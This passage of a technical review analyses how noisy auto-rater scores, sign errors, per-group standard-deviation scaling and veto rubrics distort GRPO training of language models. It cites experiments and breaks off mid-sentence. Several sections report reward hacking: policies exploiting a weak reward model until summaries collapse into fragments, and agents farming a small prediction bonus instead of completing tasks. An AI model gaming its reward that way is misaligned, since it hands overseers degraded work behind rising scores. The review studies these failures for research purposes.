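These results could mean that noise only slows training, because errors in random directions largely cancel over many batches. This requires the errors to average zero for every kind of response the policy can learn to produce, and training to last long enough for them to cancel.

An experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) supports this reading. Hou trained OLMo-2-0425-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on grade-school mathematics problems, using GRPO with 32 problems and 256 responses per step for only 80 steps. A program graded the answers, and Hou reversed some of its verdicts at random. Test accuracy rose from 18.3% to 44.4% with correct verdicts. With 10% of the verdicts reversed, two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%, so the noise did not measurably reduce accuracy. With 30% reversed, two runs kept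 61% and 83% of the gain in an interim check on a different set of problems.

Hou also trained the model on a reward that depended only on whether the answer was in the required format. The model learned to use the format 97% of the time, but its accuracy reached only 26.0% and 22.5% in two runs.

Hou's program decided whether to reverse a verdict by a calculation on the text of the response, so identical responses would always have received the same verdict. Strictly speaking, these errors were fixed, but they were of a kind that does little harm because the policy cannot learn to repeat what triggers them. The study is small, with a single run on correct verdicts, and the program's reversed verdicts are much simpler than an auto-rater's errors.

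The other reading is that noise misdirects training. Even zero-mean noise can do this, because the proof above covers one update from a given policy, and each update changes the policy that generates the next responses. If a few unlucky steps make a good kind of answer rare, later groups may not contain it, and the algorithm then cannot correct the mistake. For noise to misdirect training, it must be large relative to the number of scores per step, training must stop before the errors cancel, or the errors must follow a pattern. If they follow a pattern, longer training makes the problem worse.

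*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) tested the effect of wrong signs directly by training Qwen3-1.7B on the same kind of mathematics problems in groups of eight and reversing the signs of a random fraction of the advantages. Final accuracy fell as that fraction grew, and reversing 5% of the signs lowered it by about 4%. This loss is surprisingly large, because reversing one sign in 20 at random shrinks the average advantage by a tenth but does not change its direction, and Hou saw no clear loss with 10% of verdicts reversed.

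Part of the difference may come from when the errors were introduced. Hou reversed verdicts before the algorithm subtracted the mean, so the advantages in each group still summed to zero. Kim reversed signs afterwards, so an update could raise or lower the probability of all the responses in a group together, which undoes some of the benefit of a baseline. The two experiments also used different models, so they do not establish the cause of the difference.

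Kim's results also show why small groups are unreliable. Kim scored 128 responses to each of 250 prompts and checked how often the advantage sign computed from a small random subset disagreed with the sign computed from all 128. Disagreements were most common in subsets of two and four. They arose without any scoring error, because a few responses give a poor estimate of the policy's average score. An auto-rater's errors would be an additional source of disagreement.

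*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) reports that injected reward noise lowered GRPO's benchmark results for Qwen3-4B-Base. Those results alone do not show whether the noise merely slowed training or made it settle at a worse point, since a slowed run would also score lower if it stopped at the same step. El Mansouri and colleagues, however, prove that when pass/fail verdicts are randomly flipped, GRPO and Dr. GRPO still improve on the starting model but settle at a worse point than they would with correct verdicts, so more training would not close the gap.

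### Wrong signs over a whole training run

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of what happens when wrong signs follow a pattern. It studies a learned reward model, a network trained on pairs of responses to predict which one a judge would prefer. Unlike an auto-rater, a reward model returns a number directly and always gives the same response the same number, so its error on that response never changes.

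In the main experiment, the policy and the reward model both started from Pythia 1B, and the task was to summarise Reddit posts. A larger reward model labelled the training pairs and served as a proxy for true quality, so the researchers could count wrong signs. They trained the policy with Dr. GRPO for 2,000 steps, using groups of eight.

The share of wrong signs grew during training. The small reward model's accuracy at comparing two of the policy's current responses fell towards chance (50%), and its scores kept rising while true quality collapsed. The policy's summaries beat human-written ones 15.7% of the time before reinforcement learning, 55.8% at the peak and 21.0% at the end. One summary from the final policy is a string of half-phrases separated by slashes.

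Ono and colleagues then tested SignCert-PO, which gives less weight to responses whose advantages could easily change sign. For each response, it calculates the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would reverse the advantage's sign. The smaller that change, the less the response counts, and the update even reverses the contribution of responses whose signs are easiest to flip. The policy finished at 60.0% with SignCert-PO and 54.3% with a simpler version that used only the size of the advantage, so most of the gain came from discounting responses close to their group's mean. A single wrong sign there may do little harm, but these errors add up when they push in the same direction at every step.

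SignCert-PO raised the final rate from 63.6% to 72.0% with Pythia 2.8B, but made no real difference with Qwen2.5 1.5B (66.0% against 66.9%). Giving the Pythia 1B reward model more training data also narrowed the gap in most cases.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in these runs. Wrong signs pull the policy towards unusual text, which the reward model judges less accurately, and this produces more wrong signs. Ono and colleagues assume that wrong signs often cause reward hacking. The success of their remedy on the weaker models supports this assumption, but they chose each method's settings using the same quality measure they report. A 30-billion-parameter auto-rater would probably be harder to exploit than a one-billion-parameter reward model, but their experiments did not train a policy against an auto-rater of that size.

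## What happens to noise when scores are divided by the group's spread

Unlike Dr. GRPO, GRPO also divides each centred score by σ, the standard deviation of the scores in the group. This cannot cause or correct a wrong sign, because σ is positive and the same for all eight responses. It changes how much the group counts relative to the other groups in the batch. Noise affects that weight because σ is calculated from the observed scores, which include the auto-rater's errors.

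### Noise in the divisor

If the errors are unrelated to quality, the variance of the observed scores is on average about the variance of true quality plus the variance of the errors. Write σ_q for the standard deviation of true quality in the group. With perfect scores, a response with a true gap of d would get an advantage of d/σ_q. With noisy scores, it gets on average about

d / √(σ_q² + σᵤ²) = (d / σ_q) × √( SNR / (1 + SNR) )

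The error in the response's score adds noise to its advantage, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(1 + SNR). The table applies both formulas to the example group, where a response with a true score of 8 should get an advantage of +1.34.

| SNR | True gaps shrink to | Average advantage of a true 8 | Standard deviation of the noise in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.00 | +1.34 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.89 | +1.20 | 0.45 |
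| 2 | 0.82 | +1.10 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.71 | +0.95 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | +0.77 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | +0.60 | 0.89 |

These figures slightly overstate the shrinkage for a group of eight. Subtracting the mean already removes an eighth of the error variance, so at an SNR of 1 the true gaps shrink to about 0.73 of their proper size.

The squares of a group's GRPO advantages always average 1, unless all the scores are equal. Noise can't make the advantages larger overall, so the noisier the scores are, the less the advantages reflect quality. Under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the spread, a true 8 keeps its average advantage of +1.50 at every SNR, but the noise in that advantage can grow without limit. Its standard deviation rises from 0.52 at an SNR of 4 to 2.09 at an SNR of 0.25.

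The shrinkage is also why the earlier proof that zero-mean noise leaves the average update unchanged does not apply to GRPO. In a group of two, for example, σ is half the difference between the scores, so GRPO gives the higher score an advantage of +1 and the lower one −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that these advantages depend only on the sign of the difference.

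Suppose two responses deserve a 6 and a 7, and each score is one point too low a quarter of the time, one point too high a quarter of the time, and otherwise correct. The better response scores higher with probability 11/16, scores lower with probability 1/16, and otherwise ties. Its average advantage is about 0.63 instead of 1. If the responses deserve a 4 and a 7, the same errors never tie the scores or reverse their order, so the average advantage stays at 1. The noise therefore makes the first prompt count less than the second on average, when they would otherwise count equally. Under Dr. GRPO, the average advantages would be 0.5 and 1.5 with or without the errors.

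### Eight equally good responses

Now suppose eight responses all deserve a 7. The auto-rater scores seven correctly and gives the last an 8. The mean is 7.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33.

| Score | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (seven responses) | −0.38 | −0.125 |
| 8 (one response) | +2.65 | +0.875 |

All of these advantages are noise. Under GRPO, the lucky response gets about twice the reinforcement of a response that truly deserves an 8 in the example group (+1.34). Under Dr. GRPO, it gets a little over half as much (+0.875 against +1.50). The size of the error makes no difference to GRPO. If the eighth score were 10, or 7.1 on a finer scale, the advantage would still be +2.65. (Software that divides the summed squares by seven gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

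A more precise auto-rater helps less than one might expect. Suppose a batch contains only the example group and a group whose responses are all equally good, and the auto-rater's errors have a variance of 1.25 in both. Under Dr. GRPO, the second group supplies 32% of the batch's total squared advantage. Cutting the error variance to a tenth lowers that share to 7%. Under GRPO, the share is 50% at either error variance, unless the second group's scores tie exactly.

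Exact ties become more common as an auto-rater improves, and some training systems, such as the GRPO variant DAPO, discard tied groups. This filter seems likely to miss many groups that contain only noise, because a single stray score breaks a tie. If an auto-rater gives each of eight equally good responses a 7 with probability 90% and an 8 with probability 10%, the scores differ in 57% of groups.

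*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) uses a stricter filter. It ranks the prompts in a batch by the variance of their rewards and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for, say, 90% of the total variance. In a batch of four example groups and four groups scored like the one above, it would keep the example groups and drop the others. But it would also favour a group of equally good responses that the auto-rater happened to score 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 and 10, because those scores have almost three times the variance of the example group. A filter based on variance removes groups with small score differences, whether or not those differences are real.

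If the stray 8 is sampling noise, the resulting advantages average to zero over many groups. But if it comes from a fixed error, such as an extra point for headings, the only response with headings gets +2.65 every time. As the policy improves and its responses become more similar in quality, such errors may become the main difference between their scores, and GRPO will still turn them into full-sized advantages.

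### A small bonus that division made large

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed a similar effect with a reward that didn't come from an auto-rater. Wang used GRPO to train language-model agents on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. An agent earned 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. At each step it also predicted what it would see next, and a program gave it a small bonus if the prediction was more accurate than the previous one. These bonuses could total at most 0.1 per episode, so they looked harmless next to the reward for success.

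In groups where every attempt failed, however, the bonus was one of the few things that differed between attempts, along with a small penalty for invalid actions. Dividing by σ cancels any constant that multiplies all the score differences in a group. Wang tried bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in all three cases, with no trend. They could exceed +2.65, the maximum for a group of eight, because the software pooled up to 200 steps into one group. All three agents ended with success rates of 1% or less. In the typical ALFWorld collapse, the agents became almost perfect at predicting their next observation and stopped completing tasks.

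When Wang removed only the division by σ, the agent did as well as one trained without the bonus. This is unusually direct evidence that division can turn a minor reward term into the main one, although it comes from a preprint by a single independent researcher. A small but consistent preference in an auto-rater could have the same effect in groups whose responses otherwise differ little.

### A lower limit on the noise

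Wang, Gui and colleagues study agents that act over several turns, such as agents that play puzzle games or shop on a website. They prove a lower limit, or floor, on how noisy GRPO's update for a single prompt must be. In the notation used so far, with V for the variance of the observed scores, the average squared error of the update is at least

(1/G) × (σᵤ² / V) × (average squared size of S)

The proof splits each response's contribution to the update into a part due to quality and a part due to the scoring error. Because the error averages zero for each response, the two parts are uncorrelated and their squared sizes add. The total is therefore at least the error part, which is σᵤ² times the average squared size of S. Averaging over G independent responses divides this by G, and GRPO's scaling divides it by V.

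The proof assumes the errors have the same variance for every response to the prompt. It also uses the prompt's true mean and standard deviation, which GRPO estimates from a few scores.

Wang, Gui and colleagues describe the floor as growing in proportion to 1/V. This growth is limited, even when scores are close together, because V includes the noise. V equals the variance of quality plus σᵤ², so σᵤ²/V is 1/(1 + SNR), which never exceeds 1. It is 0.2 at an SNR of 4, 0.5 at an SNR of 1 and 0.8 at an SNR of 0.25. Without division, the factor would be σᵤ² itself, which does not depend on how much the responses differ in quality. As in the equal-quality example, the prompts whose responses differ least in quality contribute the most noise under GRPO.

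Their experiments support parts of this account. In one, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and updated the model on only a quarter of the prompts at each step. It solved 21.1% of test puzzles when they used the quarter with the highest reward variance, 19.5% with the next, and 10.7% and 11.0% with the two lowest. The model evidently learned less from prompts whose responses earned similar rewards, but this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of division because all four runs used the same algorithm.

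A better test is to compare the variance filter's effect on GRPO and Dr. GRPO. If division gives too much weight to low-variance groups, the filter should help GRPO more. It did on Sokoban, where both algorithms reached 12.1% without the filter, and adding it raised GRPO's result by 9.0 points and lowered Dr. GRPO's by 0.4. The pattern did not hold on the other three tasks. On two mathematics tasks, the filter affected both algorithms similarly. On FrozenLake, a game about crossing a slippery grid, it lowered GRPO's result by 3.0 points and raised Dr. GRPO's by 0.6.

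They also added noise directly in FrozenLake by making the agent's moves more random. The filter clearly improved results when up to half the moves were random, but its advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%. At that level, high reward variance mostly reflects luck, so selecting for it no longer selects useful prompts.

### Training with and without division

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains the most relevant experiment for auto-raters. The researchers model a reward as true usefulness plus noise, and likewise conclude that dividing by σ magnifies noise when scores are close together, because it gives every prompt the same total weight. They expect division to help when rewards are reliable and to hurt when they are noisy and tightly clustered.

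To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with eight responses per prompt. Athene-RM-8B, a learned reward model, scored the quality of each response. They trained with this score alone and with two rewards that multiply it by a measure of how much a response differs from the others in its group. The table gives the trained model's win rates, as judged by GPT-4o, on AlpacaEval 2.0 (corrected for length) and the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0.

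| Reward | AlpacaEval, divided by σ | AlpacaEval, not divided | Arena-Hard, divided by σ | Arena-Hard, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 48.7 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Quality × different wording | 48.5 | 53.8 | 65.3 | 71.9 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6 | 55.2 | 69.7 | 68.8 |

Leaving out the division improved five of the six results. The responses also became more varied in all three cases.

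Li, Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers and the rewards contained essentially no noise. Dividing by the group's spread made almost no difference to average accuracy on four competition benchmarks, which was 23.4% with division and 23.5% without it.

The results fit their explanation but do not establish that noise was the cause, because nobody measured or varied the noise in the reward model. A reward model's errors are fixed, so the experiment does not directly test sampling noise. They trained one model for each method, and the Arena-Hard intervals for quality alone overlap slightly.

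The mathematics result has another possible explanation. In a group of eight with pass/fail rewards, σ is always between 0.33 (one response passes) and 0.5 (four pass), unless all eight rewards are equal. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that dividing by σ is therefore within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant. The division could hardly have mattered much in the mathematics runs, however reliable the rewards were. With whole-number scores from 1 to 10, σ can be anywhere from 0.33 to 4.5, a nearly fourteenfold range, so dividing by it can change the relative weights of prompts far more.

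### Reasons to keep the division

The auto-rater is noisier on some prompts than on others, although the analysis so far has assumed equal noise. The repeated scores that Patel and colleagues collected were much steadier for some responses than for others. Two groups could have the same true spread as the example group, but a typical error of 0.5 points in one and 3 points in the other. σ would then be about 1.2 in the first and 3.2 in the second, so GRPO would give the noisier group less than half the weight of the other. Dr. GRPO would weight the two equally, and nearly all the noise in the update would come from the noisier group.

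Division thus helps when σ varies between prompts mainly because the auto-rater is noisier on some than on others, since it reduces the influence of the noisiest scores. But if σ varies mainly because the policy's responses differ more in quality on some prompts, division gives less weight to the prompts the policy could learn the most from. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan vehicle paths, encountered this problem. Groups with unsafe plans had more widely spread rewards than groups with safe ones, so GRPO gave less weight to the cases that mattered most for safety.

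Division also keeps the advantages at a predictable size, which is part of El Mansouri and colleagues' case for it. Removing it can upset settings that engineers chose with division in place. *Plan-R1* points out that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5, so division at least doubles every advantage. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing division shrinks advantages by nearly a factor of three for groups of eight, which is the figure for a group with a single pass. Smaller advantages make the penalty for drifting away from the starting model relatively stronger, which can hold back learning, so *Plan-R1* replaces σ with a fixed constant.

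This may be why GRPO did so much better than Dr. GRPO in one of the comparisons by Wang, Gui and colleagues. On FrozenLake, where the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, GRPO's best success rate without the filter was 70.9% and Dr. GRPO's was 23.2%. On the other three tasks, the two were within a point. Removing the division can have the opposite effect when scores run from 1 to 10. The example group has a σ of 1.12, so its advantages become slightly larger and the penalty relatively weaker.

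### One standard deviation for the whole batch

A compromise is to subtract each group's own mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. In the training setup of Patel and colleagues, that would mean one divisor calculated from 512 scores instead of 64 divisors calculated from eight scores each. The advantages stay at a predictable size, and a single odd score has little effect on the divisor.

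Within a batch, the groups keep the same relative weights as under Dr. GRPO. If the batch's standard deviation is 1.5, the lucky 8 among the equally good responses gets +0.58, and a true 8 in the example group gets +1.00. The compromise also shares Dr. GRPO's weakness, since prompts with especially noisy auto-rater scores keep their full influence.

Li, Jiang and colleagues compared the two divisors while training models to recommend films. Each request came from Reddit, where several users had replied with suggestions. The policy wrote eight lists of 20 titles per request, and the standard method rewarded a list for titles that one randomly chosen user had named. This reward is very noisy, with the choice of user accounting for 85% of the variance of the advantages. The researchers also tried rewarding any title that at least one user had named, and rewarding each title by the share of users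 who had named it. The table gives the percentage of users' suggestions that appeared in a two-billion-parameter model's lists.

| Reward for a title | Divided by the group's σ | Divided by the batch's σ |
|---|---|---|
| One random user named it | 20.97 | 20.43 |
| Any user named it | 22.53 | 21.84 |
| Share of users who named it | 22.53 | 21.95 |

The group's σ did slightly better with all three rewards. With larger models, the choice of divisor made no clear difference for the second reward. For the first, the group's σ did better in six of ten combinations of model and dataset and the batch's in four, mostly by about half a point or less. These small differences are unsurprising for the first two rewards, which can only be 0 or 1 and so leave little room for σ to vary.

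The third reward is closer to an auto-rater's scores because it can take many values. With 40 users, a list containing a title that only one user named can get the same advantage, after division by the group's σ, as a list containing a title that all 40 named. In one run with Llama-3.2-3B, the policy suddenly moved very far from its starting point after about 850 steps, and training broke down. A run with a different model and a control on list length was stable, so Li, Jiang and colleagues regard this amplification as a worst case.

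They also varied the noise by averaging the reward over one, two, four or all of the users. When they divided by the batch's σ, recall on validation requests rose by 1.4 points in total as the noise fell. The gain disappeared when they used the group's σ, possibly because averaging shrinks the differences between the lists' rewards and dividing by the group's σ scales them back up.

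## How one extreme score changes every advantage in the group

Most of the errors considered so far were small. Patel and colleagues warn that a single badly wrong score can skew its group's mean and standard deviation, which damages the update for every response in the group. The example group shows how this happens.

### An 8 scored as 1

Suppose the auto-rater gives a score of 1 to one of the two responses that deserve an 8, and scores the other seven responses correctly. The group's mean falls from 6.5 to 5.625, and its standard deviation rises from 1.118 to 1.996.

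| True score | Score given | GRPO advantage if all scores were correct | GRPO advantage with the false 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −1.34 | −0.31 |
| 6 | 6 | −0.45 | +0.19 |
| 7 | 7 | +0.45 | +0.69 |
| 8 | 8 | +1.34 | +1.19 |
| 8 | 1 | +1.34 | −2.32 |

The misjudged response, one of the two best answers, is affected most. The update now discourages it far more strongly than it would have discouraged a response that scored 5. It also accounts for two-thirds of the group's total squared advantage, up from less than a quarter.

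The advantages of the two responses scored 6 change from negative to positive, although the auto-rater scored both correctly. A 6 is below the group's true average but above the average that includes the wrong score, so the update reinforces both responses.

The extreme score also shrinks the difference in advantage between correctly scored responses. Without it, a one-point difference in quality produces a 0.89 difference in advantage. With it, the same point produces a difference of 0.50, or 56% of the original. The seven correctly scored responses are still in the right order, but the differences between them affect the policy little more than half as much as they should.

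### The limit as the error grows

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, work out what one false score does to a group of any size. Add an error Δ to one score r and leave the other scores alone. The mean moves by Δ/G, and the variance becomes

σ² + 2Δ(r − μ)/G + (G − 1)Δ²/G²

where μ and σ are the values before the error. In the example, Δ is −7 and the three terms are 1.25, −2.63 and 5.36. They add up to 3.98, the square of 1.996.

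When the error is very large, the last term swamps the other two, and the standard deviation approaches |Δ| × √(G − 1)/G. The false score then lies about Δ(G − 1)/G from the mean, and every other score lies about −Δ/G from it. Dividing these distances by the standard deviation gives the limits:

- The misjudged response's advantage approaches √(G − 1), with the sign of the error.
- Every other advantage approaches 1/√(G − 1), with the opposite sign.

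As one score becomes more extreme, the group's standard deviation grows while the difference between any two correct scores stays fixed. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore pushes the advantages of the correct scores closer together. In a group of eight, the extreme score's advantage approaches 2.65 in magnitude, and the other seven approach 0.38 with the opposite sign.

No GRPO advantage can exceed √(G − 1), whatever the scores. The advantages in a group sum to zero, and their squares sum to at most G. If one advantage is M, the other G − 1 must add up to −M. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, and it is then M²/(G − 1). So M² + M²/(G − 1) cannot exceed G, which means M² cannot exceed G − 1.

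The next table varies the false score given to the same response. The score of −92 is impossible on a 1-to-10 scale and is included only to show how the limit works.

| Score given to a true 8 | Its advantage | Advantage of a true 6 | Contrast remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (correct) | +1.34 | −0.45 | 100% |
| 6 | −0.26 | −0.26 | 115% |
| 4 | −1.63 | 0 | 91% |
| 2 | −2.19 | +0.15 | 65% |
| 1 | −2.32 | +0.19 | 56% |
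| −92 | −2.64 | +0.37 | 3% |
| Limit | −2.65 | +0.38 | 0% |

A moderate error increases the contrast between the other advantages, because it moves a high score towards the middle of the group and narrows the spread of scores. The erroneous score compresses the other advantages only if it is 4 or lower, and it gives the 6s positive advantages only if it is 3 or lower.

### Bounded scales and larger groups

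On a scale from 1 to 10, no error can exceed nine points. How close a false score comes to the limit depends on how far it lies from the other scores compared with how much those scores differ among themselves. Write D for its distance from the mean of the others, and v for the variance of the others. Some rearrangement gives the size of its advantage as

√(G − 1) / √(1 + Gv/D²)

In the example, D is 5.29 and v is 1.06, which again gives an advantage of 2.32. If the other scores are all equal, v is zero and the false score's advantage equals the limit, however small the error. This happened with the eight equally good responses earlier.

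This also happens in any pass/fail group where one verdict differs from the rest. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of a passing response as √(fails/passes). For one pass among eight responses, that is √7, the +2.65 seen earlier. A learned reward model, such as the one Li, Tian and colleagues use in their contamination tests, may have unbounded scores, so a large enough error can push an advantage close to the limit even when the other scores differ.

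A larger group raises the limit √(G − 1), so the misjudged response can receive an advantage of larger magnitude. But its score contributes less to the mean and variance, so it distorts the other responses' advantages less. The table shows groups with the same mix of true scores as the example (equal numbers of 5s, 6s, 7s and 8s), in which the auto-rater scores one 8 as a 1.

| Group size | Advantage of the misjudged response | Limit | Advantage of a true 6 | Contrast remaining |
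|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.65 | −1.73 | +0.55 | 49% |
| 8 | −2.32 | −2.65 | +0.19 | 56% |
| 16 | −3.02 | −3.87 | −0.04 | 67% |
| 64 | −4.16 | −7.94 | −0.30 | 86% |

In the group of four, even the 5 gets a slightly positive advantage. In the group of 16, the advantages of the 6s keep the correct sign but are close to zero.

Larger groups are also more likely to contain a false score, though each false score does less damage. If the auto-rater makes an error like this on 2% of responses, about 15% of groups of eight contain at least one, compared with 73% of groups of 64.

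### The same error without division by the spread

Dr. GRPO and MaxRL use the same shifted mean as GRPO, so they also penalize the misjudged response and reinforce the 6s, but they do not compress the contrast.

| True score | Score given | Dr. GRPO, all correct | Dr. GRPO, false 1 | MaxRL, all correct | MaxRL, false 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −1.50 | −0.625 | −0.23 | −0.11 |
| 6 | 6 | −0.50 | +0.375 | −0.08 | +0.07 |
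| 7 | 7 | +0.50 | +1.375 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| 8 | 8 | +1.50 | +2.375 | +0.23 | +0.42 |
| 8 | 1 | +1.50 | −4.625 | +0.23 | −0.82 |

Under Dr. GRPO, a one-point difference in quality produces a one-unit difference in advantage, with or without the error. Under MaxRL, the error makes that difference in advantage 16% larger, because the false score lowers the mean that MaxRL divides by.

This doesn't make Dr. GRPO safer overall. Within the group, the misjudged response has the same share of the update under all three formulas, since each formula divides all the centred scores by a single number. The formulas differ in how much weight they give the group in the batch. Under Dr. GRPO, the false score raises the group's total squared advantage from 10 to 31.9, so a badly scored prompt gains influence over the policy. Under GRPO, the total stays at 8, so the correctly scored responses lose as much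 squared advantage as the misjudged one gains.

Replacing the mean with a baseline that resists outliers would not remove this trade-off. Li, Tian and colleagues prove that if a formula subtracts such a baseline and divides by one number per group, then as the error grows, either the misjudged response's advantage grows without limit or the advantages of all the others shrink to zero.

### A score that is far too high

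Suppose the auto-rater scores one of the 5s as a 10. The mean rises to 7.125 and the standard deviation to 1.45. Under GRPO, the poor response gets an advantage of +1.98, more than three times the +0.60 that each 8 gets. The advantage of the 7s turns negative, at −0.09, and contrast falls by 23%. Dr. GRPO gives the poor response +2.875 and the 7s −0.125, with no loss of contrast. Under MaxRL, contrast falls by 9% because the mean has risen.

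Contrast falls less than before only because the example group's scores are in the upper half of the scale, which leaves less room for upward errors. On the harder prompt with true scores of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, a 2 scored as a 10 gets an advantage of +2.40 under GRPO. The 4s drop to −0.22, and contrast falls to 49%. Groups are therefore more exposed to false scores at the opposite end of the scale from their true scores.

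If the error recurs, a false high score is probably more dangerous than a false low one. It trains the policy to produce more responses like the one it was given for, and these collect more false high scores, whereas a false low score makes the responses that trigger it rarer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic graders, describes a training run in which a weak auto-rater graded medical answers against a rubric. Among the criteria that the policy newly got credit for, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong auto-rater showed no such trend.

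### Rubrics in which one violation decides the score

A rubric can produce extreme scores by design. In the one Patel and colleagues use, a response that breaks any of the five requirements gets the lowest score, whatever its other merits. The requirements rule out harmful content, invented facts, departures from the prompt's instructions, leaked personal data or "preachy" moralising, and attempts to game the score through padding, flattery or hollow formatting.

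Some of these overlap with the softer criteria. Padding slightly lowers a response's conciseness score, but the response loses its entire score if the auto-rater classifies the padding as gaming. Headings and bullet points raise the clarity score unless they seem to hide poor content. The veto probably causes jumps of several points in borderline judgements like these, although Patel and colleagues did not test the rule separately.

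For example, suppose a response deserves an 8, and the auto-rater gives it an 8 on 80% of calls but flags a violation and gives it a 1 on the other 20%. The variance of these scores is 7.84, more than six times the variance of true quality in the example group. The average score is 6.6, so the rule also adds a fixed error of −1.4.

If the other seven scores are correct, this response's average advantage falls from +1.50 to +0.28 under Dr. GRPO, and from +1.34 to +0.61 under GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, helps here because it limits the effect of an occasional veto.

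Several other training methods build a veto into the reward calculation:

- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two of them are only partly satisfied. A criterion that slips from 0.50 to 0.49 can therefore wipe out the reward.
- *CARE* (2026) does the same when a response breaks any rule added to stop reward hacking.
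- *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, removes credit for both the answer and the rubric when its verifier confirms a listed pitfall.

Veto rules prevent a response from making up for a serious fault by doing well on easy criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) limits the veto by dividing the rubric into groups of related criteria. One failure removes the response's credit only for that group, so a wrong verdict distorts the score less.

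*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) uses the rubric only to accept or reject whole groups of responses, not as part of the reward. A wrong verdict can therefore discard a useful group, but it cannot add an extreme score to one. On both a text-revision task and a medical task, this version did better than one that merged the rubric into the reward. The paper attributes the difference to empty answers that still earned partial credit, so the result is not direct evidence about noise.

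### How often false vetoes might happen

There seem to be no published measurements of false vetoes during training. The closest figures concern ordinary rubric criteria. *Checking the Checkers* cites a comparison in which a weak auto-rater, measured against a panel of frontier models, had a false-negative rate of 6.8% on medical rubrics and 4.4% on scientific ones. If an auto-rater checked five requirements and made independent errors at these rates, it would veto between 20% and 30% of the responses that met all five. In practice, errors probably cluster on the same responses, which would lower the figure, and a stronger auto-rater should make fewer errors.

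Adding checks can make an auto-rater much too strict. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a checklist-based auto-rater passed 95.8% of correct reports at first, but only 70.8% after four rounds of revision to the checklist. The test covered only eight environments and involved no policy training.

The weak auto-rater made the opposite mistake more often, with false-positive rates of 10.3% on medical rubrics and 19.8% on scientific ones. Under a veto rule, missing a real violation produces a false high score. If the eighth response in the example group invented a fact and deserved a 1, but the auto-rater missed the error and gave it an 8, its advantage would be +1.34 instead of −2.32.

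### Misread, unfinished and unreadable output

An auto-rater can also score a criterion backwards. "Yes" is good for most criteria but bad for those that describe a fault, such as "invents a source". If the auto-rater confuses the two, a faultless response can trigger a veto. *V-Rubrics* words every pitfall as something the response should avoid, so a 1 always means success. This should make the mistake less likely.

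Some extreme scores come from a program rather than an auto-rater. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, gives a fixed reward of −0.5 to any attempt that runs out of tokens before finishing. An unfinished attempt may well deserve a low reward, but that reward still shrinks the differences between the other attempts' advantages, just as a mistaken score of the same value would.

A program also needs a rule for handling auto-rater replies in which it cannot find a score. Patel and colleagues list such parsing errors as a source of noise. Their frequency varies widely. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found none in 72,620 replies, but in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), Gemini-Flash returned malformed output for 153 of 735 pairs of texts.

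*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that one Qwen3 model's output was almost always readable, except when the researchers asked it to reason step by step in Greek. Some auto-raters also returned correctly formatted but empty replies, which are harder for a program to catch.

Even a 3% failure rate would affect about 22% of groups of eight. If the program treats a missing score as the lowest one, an 8 becomes a 1 and distorts the group's advantages as shown in the first table. The program can easily avoid this by asking for the score again or leaving the response out. In the example, the seven remaining scores have a mean of 6.29, and the 6s still have a negative advantage of −0.28.

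## Pass/fail verdicts and errors that shift the expected score

In the middle of the scale, random upward and downward errors can cancel. But a response that deserves the maximum score of 10 can only be marked down, so its average score is too low.

Suppose an auto-rater scores responses from 1 to 10. Its judgement is three points too high on a quarter of its calls, three points too low on another quarter and correct on the rest, and any judgement outside the scale is replaced by the nearest allowed score. A response worth 7 still averages 7, but one worth 8 averages 7.75, one worth 9 averages 8.5 and one worth 10 averages 9.25. The average gap between the 7 and the 10 is therefore 2.25 points instead of 3. By the earlier definitions, the missing 0.75 points are a fixed error, even though they come from randomness. Averages rise at the bottom of the scale, where a response worth 1 averages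 1.75.

In the example group, only the two 8s are close enough to the top of the scale to be affected, and each loses a quarter of a point. The loss grows as the policy improves, because more of its responses then deserve a 9 or a 10.

### Verdicts with no middle

Pass/fail verdicts are the extreme case, since every response is at one end of the scale or the other. Let a be the false-positive rate, the probability that the auto-rater passes a wrong response. Let b now be the false-negative rate, the probability that it fails a correct one. If a share p of the policy's responses are correct, the expected verdict is

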